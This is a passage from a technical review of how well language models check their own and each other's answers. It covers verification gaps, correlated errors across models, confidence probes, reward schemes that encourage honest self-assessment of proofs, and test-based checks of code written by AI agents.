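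Because some tests are easier to pass by luck, they adjusted each agreement rate $C$ for the rate expected by chance, $c$:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C-c}{1-c}.$$

A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The study then compared the scores with how often each model repeated mistakes from a physician-confirmed collection of medical errors, adjusting for the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, with roughly 12% higher odds of a mistake for each 0.1 rise in the score.

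This association is fragile. It held between models, but within a model, being especially consistent about one concept did not help predict mistakes on that concept (the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.147 and was no longer significant). Although there were 440 combinations of model and concept, the comparison between models rests on only ten models. Much of the association also came from one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it.

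Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves most of what it reads would look consistent on many of the tests, and might also be careless with medical advice. They also did not measure whether the models accepted their own medical mistakes, so the study is not direct evidence of own-error dependence. It does weaken the case for using agreement between generator and evaluator as a proxy for accuracy, because the models whose two roles agreed most were not the safer ones.

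## Which errors self-evaluation catches

A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again will miss any error it repeats. It is more likely to catch the error if it can test the answer by a method that doesn't depend on the original mistake.

Suppose a model factorises $x^2 - x - 12 = 0$ with the signs reversed and answers 3, when the solutions are 4 and -3. Substituting 3 gives 9 - 3 - 12 = -6 instead of 0, which exposes the mistake even if the model would reverse the signs every time it factorised the equation. But if the model had turned a word problem into the wrong equation, a correct solution of that equation would pass, because the check starts after the mistake.

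A model usually has fewer other ways to check a fact. If it misremembers when a treaty was signed, it may catch the error if it also remembers that one of the signatories had died by then. Otherwise, it can only consult its memory again, which helps only if it can recognise the correct date after failing to recall it.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers. Suppose a generator $f$ gives answer $y$ to problem $x$ with probability $f(y \mid x)$, and an evaluator $g$ gives that answer a weight $w_g(x,y)$, such as 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The filtered answers then have probabilities

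$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\,w_g(x,y).$$

If $J$ is the average accuracy over all problems, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

In self-evaluation, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The generation-verification gap resembles verifier gain, except that each problem's answers are filtered separately and every problem then has equal weight. In the earlier example with two kinds of problem, the generator's accuracy was 50%. Pooled precision was 67%, so verifier gain is 17 points. Unlimited resampling succeeded on 56% of problems, so the generation-verification gap is only about 6 points.

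Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The table shows results for three Qwen-2 models on 3,610 factual questions and 288 Sudoku puzzles on 4×4 grids.

| Model size | Accuracy on facts | Gap on facts | Accuracy on Sudoku | Gap on Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion** | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| **7 billion** | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | -0.1 |
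| **72 billion** | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on Sudoku but added almost nothing on factual questions. Checking a finished Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated digits, but this doesn't help a model that can't do it reliably. The smaller models gained nothing on Sudoku either.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the tasks, because the models reasoned in words before judging a Sudoku grid, while the scores on the factual task came directly from the probability of the word "Correct". On mathematics, Song and colleagues found this direct method less reliable than reasoning first.

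Lu and colleagues, whose models reasoned before every verdict, found a similar division between tasks. Checking helped most with mathematics problems, Sudoku and logical formulas, and less with matrix multiplication and questions that required specialist knowledge or common sense. These results are averages for each kind of pairing. When models checked their own answers, the gains were small on every task.

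There is a mathematical shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues explain the matrix result by saying that there is none. To test whether $AB = C$, one can pick a random vector $v$ and compare $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$, which usually exposes an error with far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices again. A model that repeats the multiplication gets no benefit from the shortcut, so the value of a check depends on the model's method as well as on the task.

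### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Newer experiments suggest that models can check facts better than the 2024 results imply. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught eight open-weight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to recognise them. Apparently, a model can remember a fact too weakly to recall it but well enough to judge whether a given answer is correct.

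Larger models show the same pattern with real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

However, the researchers supplied those false scores, and a model's own wrong answers would probably be harder for it to reject.

Models can also recognize a claim as true when it no longer is. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated version, the models gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given music chart rank if it had held that rank a week earlier or later. More reasoning did not improve overall accuracy in judging facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

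In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and then judged each answer. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. By these rates, about 82% of the accepted answers were correct, a verifier gain of about 6 points. Its rejections were more informative, since roughly 85% of the rejected answers were wrong.

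Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, even plausible ones, than at rejecting its own. But its own errors all came from questions it had failed, as in Tsui's comparison.

### Internal confidence signals

If a model accepts a wrong answer, its activations might still contain a sign of the error. Kumaran and colleagues looked for one at the line break immediately after Gemma's answer, where the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a verdict.

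A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, was trained to predict whether Gemma would accept each answer. Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a random accepted answer above a random rejected one, so guessing would score 0.5. Among wrong answers, the probe scored 0.958, while the best prediction from Gemma's stated confidence and other outputs scored 0.715. The probability Gemma had assigned to the answer's tokens scored 0.481, no better than guessing.

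Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state contains more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. But the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. It distinguished the errors Gemma would catch from those it would miss, so for the missed errors, the activations usually predicted acceptance. This shows that Gemma had largely formed its verdict before being asked for one, but not that it internally represented the errors it accepted as errors.

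The activations predicted successful correction much less well. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which of these would be correct. The probe scored 0.614, somewhat better than chance but too weak to be much use in deciding which answers to revise. The equivalent score was 0.774 for Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions and 0.862 for Gemma on judging how two sentences are logically related.

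An intervention confirmed that the signal can affect the verdict. When the researchers corrupted the answer inside the network, Gemma could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break recovered about 74% of its ability to tell them apart. Removing the signal from the line break while leaving the answer intact had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carried much of the same information.

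A second attempt raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain the improvement. But the second prompt differed from the first, and in some cases that alone may have made Gemma switch between two almost equally likely answers.

### Omissions and contradictions

Some errors are easier to spot in the text than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted three kinds of error into explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations. They showed each of 800 people one explanation and asked whether its reasoning contained a mistake.

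| Explanation | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| **No inserted error** | 15.5% |
| **Important step omitted** | 39.4% |
| **Invented detail** | 66.3% |
| **Contradiction** | 69.0% |

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, had the same weakness. As evaluators, they usually detected contradictions and invented details but missed omissions far more often. Omissions were also the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six such models.

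A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but noticing an omission requires knowing what should be there. Kumaran and colleagues cite related evidence from arithmetic, where Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *The validation gap* that small models detected errors largely by matching digits in the text. Such matching can catch a number that changes from one line to the next, but not a wrong number that stays the same throughout.

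Self-evaluation should be particularly bad at catching omissions, because a consideration the model missed while generating an answer may not come up during the check either. Park and colleagues did not test this, because they inserted the errors themselves. Moral reasoning is also an unusual test, since people can disagree about which considerations an explanation needs.

### Hard problems and strong generators

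Problem difficulty affects the evaluation of correct and wrong answers differently. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge their own and each other's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

Evaluators accepted correct answers more often as the problems became easier, but they did not get consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong answers. This is roughly what would happen if evaluators often solved the problem again. They would reject correct answers more often on hard problems, but would accept a wrong answer only if they made the same mistake, which can happen on both easy and hard problems.

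Evaluators caught fewer mistakes from strong generators than from weak ones. A likely explanation is that a strong model's wrong solutions contain fewer obvious faults. Stronger models also make a larger share of their errors on hard problems, but this probably isn't the main reason, because difficulty alone had no consistent effect on how often evaluators rejected wrong answers.

An evaluator's own problem-solving ability also helped, but how much depended on the problem's difficulty. On medium problems, evaluation improved roughly linearly with ability. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones, it helped only above a certain level.

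Song and colleagues had already found that the generation-verification gap grew with a larger evaluator and shrank with a larger generator. When a model checks itself, upgrading it makes its errors harder to find but also makes it better at finding them, so the net effect can be positive or negative.

### Choosing among its own samples

A model that samples several answers can use its own judgment to choose a correct one. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* on 86 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems, but chose a correct answer on only 41.9%.

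GPT-5.4-mini had at least one correct answer among its eight for 47 problems, and it chose a correct one for 36 of them (77%). Some of those choices were easy because most of the eight answers were correct. A fairer measure is how much the model's judgment improved on a random pick. Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible improvement, which implies that a random pick would have been right about 35% of the time. Self-selection therefore added about 7 of the 20 percentage points available. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible improvement.

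The model's judgment therefore helped but missed most of the potential gain. Jain also argues that the shortfall grows as models become more capable, because it was larger for the stronger of the two generators, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The scores are also low by 2026 standards, so the results may not apply to models that are more capable or have more time to reason.

Self-checking did worse on easier problems. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Asking the models to check their answers to grade-school mathematics problems did not improve accuracy for any of them. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 percentage points, while larger models' losses were small enough to be due to chance. Some Gemma models scored higher on short programming problems after self-checking, but those gains were also within the margin of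 error.

One likely reason is that most first answers to grade-school problems are right, so a check can easily make more right answers wrong than it corrects, as a refinement loop can. Some of the remaining errors were also hard for other models to detect. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a stronger model from Google, accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model.

### Training a model to judge its answers

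A model can learn to filter its answers better only if it has a source of correct verdicts. Song and colleagues trained models over several rounds on answers the models had approved themselves. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. After several rounds, the models were also less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts. The training had removed the errors the models could detect, and may have reinforced wrong answers that they accepted.

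In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used an answer key during training. The model solves a mathematics problem several times, and a program labels each answer right or wrong. The model then sees the problem and one of its answers, and earns a reward if its verdict on the answer matches the label. Half of the answers in each batch are correct, so a model that accepts every answer is right only half the time.

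The training algorithm compares several verdicts on the same answer. If verdict $j$ earns reward $r_j$, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes verdicts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For example, if six of eight verdicts are right and each right verdict earns 1 point, the right ones get an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong ones about -1.73.

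Chen and colleagues tested the trained evaluators on another model's solutions. The table compares the evaluators with the original models and with versions trained only to solve problems.

| Model | Original | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| **Qwen2.5 3B** | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The smallest model clearly benefited from learning to judge, but for the largest, learning to judge was hardly better than learning to solve. Models trained only to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and used shorter reasoning. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised average problem-solving accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points compared with training only to solve.

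Chen and colleagues discard every problem on which all the sampled answers are wrong, because such problems are usually too hard for the model to learn from. This also removes many of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found hard to detect, which limits what the training can do about shared blind spots.

In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two models to solve problems and judge their own answers in a single process. They had found that separate, general-purpose evaluators added little to generators trained for reasoning, and attributed this to a mismatch between the generators' output and the text the evaluators had learned to judge. After this training, the models solved more problems and could improve further by checking several of their own answers. Similarity between generator and evaluator can therefore help as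 well as harm, because an evaluator may judge familiar kinds of solution more accurately if its training included their typical mistakes.

### Rewarding honest assessments of proofs

An answer key is little help in grading a mathematical proof, because the reasoning itself has to be correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore first trained an evaluator on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for serious flaws. They added a check on whether the faults the evaluator listed were real. Without it, the evaluator could have earned full marks by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons.

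The generator initially judged its own proofs badly. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the trained evaluator could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for both tasks. If the evaluator gives the proof a score of $s$, the generator gives itself $s'$, and $m$ is the quality of its written assessment from 0 to 1, a correctly formatted reply earns

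$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

The table shows the highest possible reward in each case.

| | Claims a score of 1 | Claims 0.5 | Claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete proof** | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| **Minor errors** | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| **Serious flaws** | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The model always gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and still more for a better proof. This encourages it to find and fix flaws before it finishes.

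For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. As with the slips and misconceptions discussed earlier, repetition helps only with flaws that the model can sometimes detect. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 checks will miss it about 0.1% of the time.

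The method also requires very few false alarms. If each check wrongly rejected a sound proof 1% of the time, the proof would pass all 64 checks only 53% of the time. This is one reason to train the evaluator not to invent faults.

Mathematicians judged that the final proofs fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Shao and colleagues report that proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the model usually identified real faults in its other proofs. The model failed to fully solve only four problems across the three competitions tested, so they provide little evidence of how often it accepts a flawed proof. Automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, so the training signal could also pass on the evaluator's blind spots.

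### Approved proofs of open problems

Open research problems are a harder test, because no one can compare the result with a known solution. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) presents Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which proposes, checks and revises solutions in a loop. The same model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, performs all three roles, according to the article *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. The evaluator marks each solution as complete, in need of fixes or critically flawed.

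Researchers applied Aletheia to 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that they classed 13 as addressed, five of them through apparently new solutions that the system found on its own. These results show that a model checking its own work can produce new mathematics, but how far to trust its approval depends on how many of the approved proofs were wrong.

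*QED* (2026) reports that figure for another system that writes and checks proofs. Its evaluator, based on GPT-5.5, examined 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects and accepted 17. Experts in the relevant fields then accepted all 17. With so few proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound. Still, this evaluator was much stricter than the small models that accepted most of their own wrong answers. It rejected 92% of the candidates, which is practical when a system can generate many more proofs than it needs.

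## Making the check less dependent on the generator

An evaluator may miss an error because of where the answer appears in the conversation, because seeing the answer biases its judgment, or because it has learned the same falsehood that caused the error. Changing the prompt can address the first two causes. Correcting for the third usually requires another model or evidence that doesn't come from a model.

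### A new conversation

The easiest remedy is to check each answer in a new conversation. This removes the effect of the error's position in the conversation, which made Khullar and colleagues' model worse at telling working patches from failing ones. The weights stay the same, though, so any bias stored in them remains. In the VeriMap audit, every verdict came from a fresh context, and the models still accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

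The new conversation also has to leave out anything that could pass on the mistake. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, warns that a second agent can inherit the first agent's misreading of the task from its code, its stated reasons or its tests. A code comment such as "dates are always in UTC" would be enough to pass on a misreading.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that coding agents' mistakes can persist across many new conversations. Ten agents worked through chains of 20 programming requests, starting a new conversation for each request but building on the same code. Hidden tests graded the code after every request, and only 14–33% of the tests that failed ever passed later, depending on the model. Nobody had asked the agents to look for old mistakes, so this is weaker evidence of how well they can find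 them than a review would be.

### Hiding the answer

A designer can also withhold the proposed answer, have the model solve the problem again and compare the two answers. This prevents the first answer from influencing the second but doesn't correct false information the model has learned. In the medical audit, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

Disagreement between the two answers is a useful warning. Jin and colleagues tested this on PMC-VQA, one of the five medical datasets. They withdrew acceptance of an answer whenever a second answer, generated without access to the first, disagreed with it. The acceptance rate fell from 72.5% to 64.9% for wrong answers and from 85.2% to 81.3% for correct ones.

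### Turning the answer into a narrow test

Substituting a root into an equation is a good check because it replaces the whole problem with a small calculation. Jin and colleagues tried to create a similar check for questions about images. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks only answers that the ordinary check has accepted. The model first answers the question again, without seeing the accepted answer, to produce a rival answer. The same model then carries out three stages, each in a fresh context.

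1. In Contrast, the model receives the two answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question about a visible feature that would tell them apart.
2. In Measure, it receives the image and that question but neither answer, and records what it sees.
3. In Bind, it receives the recorded observation and the two answers, unlabelled and in random order. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

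The acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer. Suppose the accepted answer is that a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and the rival is that it shows fluid around the lungs. Contrast might produce the question "How wide is the heart compared with the chest?" If the model then reports that the heart takes up about 40% of the chest's width, which is normal, Bind should favour the rival, and the program withdraws the acceptance. The rival only helps determine what to look for and doesn't count as a vote.

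Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer. This matches the paper's averages by model, where false acceptance falls from 59.4% to 44.8%. The averages by dataset don't quite agree, since they show a fall from 58.9% to 39.5% over the same 30 combinations.

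One drawback of MirageCheck is that it rejects more correct answers. The table compares three checks on PMC-VQA. The last column shows how much passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct.

| Check | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary check** | 85.2% | 72.5% | 1.18 |
| **Ordinary check plus second answer** | 81.3% | 64.9% | 1.25 |
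| **MirageCheck** | 68.6% | 40.3% | 1.70 |

If a generator is right 40% of the time, about 44% of the answers that pass the ordinary check are correct, compared with 53% of those that pass MirageCheck. Greater strictness alone can't explain this difference, because randomly rejecting some of the answers that the ordinary check accepts would lower the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers by the same factor. The odds that an accepted answer is correct would stay the same.

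MirageCheck's extra model calls don't explain the result either. It needed about nine calls per answer, so Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among nine ordinary checks. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and 89% of correct ones, while MirageCheck accepted 56% and 75%. This comparison covers only the 46% of cases in which every method returned a verdict.

Narrowing the question seems to have mattered more than hiding the answers. On part of another dataset, leaving out the Contrast step raised false acceptance from 53% to 72%. Showing the model both answers during the Measure step raised it by only 3 percentage points, and revealing which answer was the original during the Bind step made no clear difference.

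MirageCheck still depends on the model to choose a relevant feature, see it correctly and draw the right conclusion. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) was 51.8%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five small models to check claims about where a marked region lay in an image, such as in the left or right half. Giving the models the exact coordinate that settled the claim raised the share of attempts with a correct verdict only from 48% to 57%, so they evidently had trouble using a decisive fact even when they had it.

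The results of repeated correction are consistent with this. MirageCheck kept repeated correction from lowering accuracy but hardly improved the answers. After five rounds of its feedback, average accuracy was 41.3%, almost exactly where it began, compared with 38.6% after ordinary feedback. The share of initially wrong runs that received at least one false acceptance dropped from 88% to 43%. MedGemma, which had the strongest own-error dependence, was an exception, and its false acceptance rose on three of five datasets.

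### Asking another model

A different model used for the check has different weights, so it may not have learned the false belief that caused an error. It is also less likely to favour the generator's style, especially if it comes from another model family. It can still share errors that most models learn from similar training data, and it may do badly on the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this overlap in more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched one third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

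Suppose a second model checks a first model's answers by solving the problems itself. If it also misses half of the questions the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will accept 30% of the first model's errors, compared with 17% if it chose its wrong answers at random.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and on the HuggingFace leaderboard each factor raised agreement by about 7 percentage points. Even with such factors held constant, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

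The comparison with random choice exaggerates how much of this comes from habits peculiar to language models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, studied 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those questions turned out to have a wrong key or more than one correct option. Such cases were too rare to account for the general pattern.

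#### Measuring how alike two models are

Raw agreement is a poor guide to shared errors, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The observed agreement, averaged over the questions $x$ in a dataset $D$, is

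$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Now let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $k_x$ the number of options for question $x$. Two independent models with the same averages would agree at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{k_x-1}.$$

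CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their score is 0.28.

The score corrects for the models' accuracy but not for the difficulty of the questions. Suppose the two models miss the same fifth of the questions but pick their wrong answers at random. They then agree on 86.7% of questions and score 0.62, although neither tends to repeat the other's wrong answers. An evaluator that solved each problem again would reject most of the other model's errors in this case, but would accept all of them if the models always chose the same wrong answer. A designer therefore can't tell from a high score how well one model would check the other.

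Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from a range of models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as their accuracy rose, and that harder questions explained little of the trend.

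Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict shared errors from ordinary text. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much smaller two responses became when a program compressed them together. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined, their distance is

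$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one, so the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then used shuffled versions of the texts to subtract the part of the distance due only to how often each character appeared.

They compared the result with how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Their chance correction accounted for how strongly other models tended toward the same wrong answer on each question, which removes at least some of the agreement caused by tempting options. The corrected rate averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar text patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139).

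With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors was weak (-0.216) but negative on all ten benchmarks. Even the least similar pairs of models shared more errors than expected by chance. The study compared models only as generators, so it's unclear how much choosing a more distant evaluator would help.

#### Whether the second model is a better evaluator

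Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains when models checked answers from other families, but the verifier also has to be good enough at the task. On the 86 AIME problems described earlier, Jain found that a stronger evaluator from another family chose the correct answer 3.5 percentage points more often than the generator did when choosing among its own answers, while a weaker one did so 2.3 points less often. The direction is plausible, but these differences amount to three and two problems.

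Some errors are hard for any evaluator to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models found faulty steps in difficult mathematical solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's poor result on its own solutions may therefore mean that those errors were harder to find, rather than that Gemini was especially likely to miss its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step as correct, whichever model had written it.

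Cuadron and Gupta's results for code are more discouraging. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, pairs of programs that the same agent had written for the same request, one correct and one wrong. Each model judged one program at a time without being told what had written it, and could write and run tests. Seven of the models accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs, while the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. On average, the verdicts were right 53% of the time.

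These cases were unusually hard because an agent had submitted every wrong program as finished, typically after its own tests had passed. The easiest errors were probably already gone, like the slips in the earlier example.

### Evidence from outside the model

Running a program provides evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion, because the computer carries out the instructions as written. Similarly, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Jain argues that systems that improve themselves in mathematics need outside checks of this kind.

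Someone still has to choose what to test and what result to expect. If the same model writes a program and its tests, one misreading can affect both. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of $100 or more, but the model takes this to mean more than $100. Its program gives no discount on an order of exactly $100 and its test expects none, so the test passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* groups such cases with the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs.

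In formal mathematics, the weak point is the statement to be proved. If a model translates a conjecture into Lean with an extra condition that no number can satisfy, the checker will accept a proof that is valid but doesn't establish the conjecture. A mathematician can reduce this risk by reading the formal statement, which takes much less work than reading a long proof.

#### Tests by the model that wrote the code

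*Coding Triangle* (2025) separates the choice of test inputs from the expected outputs. When models wrote both, their solutions scored up to 40% higher than on the reference tests. When the models generated random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, the solutions scored at most 5% higher. Wrong expected outputs therefore seem to have hidden more errors than poorly chosen inputs did. The models' solutions still failed some of their own tests, so those tests caught some mistakes.

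Models write worse tests for a faulty program when they have seen its code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models solve programming problems and kept the faulty solutions that failed no more than half of the reference tests. Tests that a model wrote after seeing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the effect.

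Writing the tests first improves the check with little extra effort, but it left three quarters of the faults undetected. Some of those faults probably came from misreadings that the model repeated when it wrote the tests. Others may have needed an unusual input that the model's tests didn't include, since the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that few reference tests exposed.

Tests can be much more effective if the expected outputs come from a source other than the generator. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs to programs after a software upgrade had changed their behaviour. The original program, running on the old software, supplied the correct outputs. In the main experiment, tests with typical inputs passed 41.0% of all the wrong candidate repairs. Adding one unusual input that the researchers chose from the upgrade's release notes cut this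 to 6.5%. Three inputs from a model that had seen the notes but not the repairs cut it to 7.0%.

In a small comparison of four models, tests by the model that made the repair were no worse than tests by another model, and the most capable model wrote the best tests. The expected outputs came from the old program, which removed one major source of correlated errors. A model could still choose uninformative inputs, but it couldn't build its own misreading into the expected outputs. The comparison therefore seems to be only limited evidence against using a different model.

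Good inputs may also help less against a stronger generator. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from existing fragments, the unusual input cut the pass rate of wrong programs from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5.6-luna, which wrote far fewer wrong programs, it cut the rate only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

#### One message from an outside check

Cuadron and Gupta measured how much a minimal outside signal helps. On average, their agents could complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains of requests. Passing the agent's own tests barely lowered the chance that a submission contained a mistake. When an agent received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair its work, average chain completion rose to 59%, with gains ranging from 1 to 22 percentage points.

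The message came from the developers' tests, so it gave the agent information that its own checks had not. Starting afresh on the same code without the message didn't help. But the repairs sometimes broke other parts of the program, and the share of chains in which a passing test later failed rose by 3 to 9 points.

False alarms did little damage. When the researchers randomly rejected correct work from two of the models, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left it working. An outside check for this kind of task can therefore be somewhat too strict without doing much harm, unlike the evaluator in a tree search.

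Repeating a bare rejection had diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one rejection and 54–59% after eight. One message naming the failing tests helped about as much as three bare rejections.
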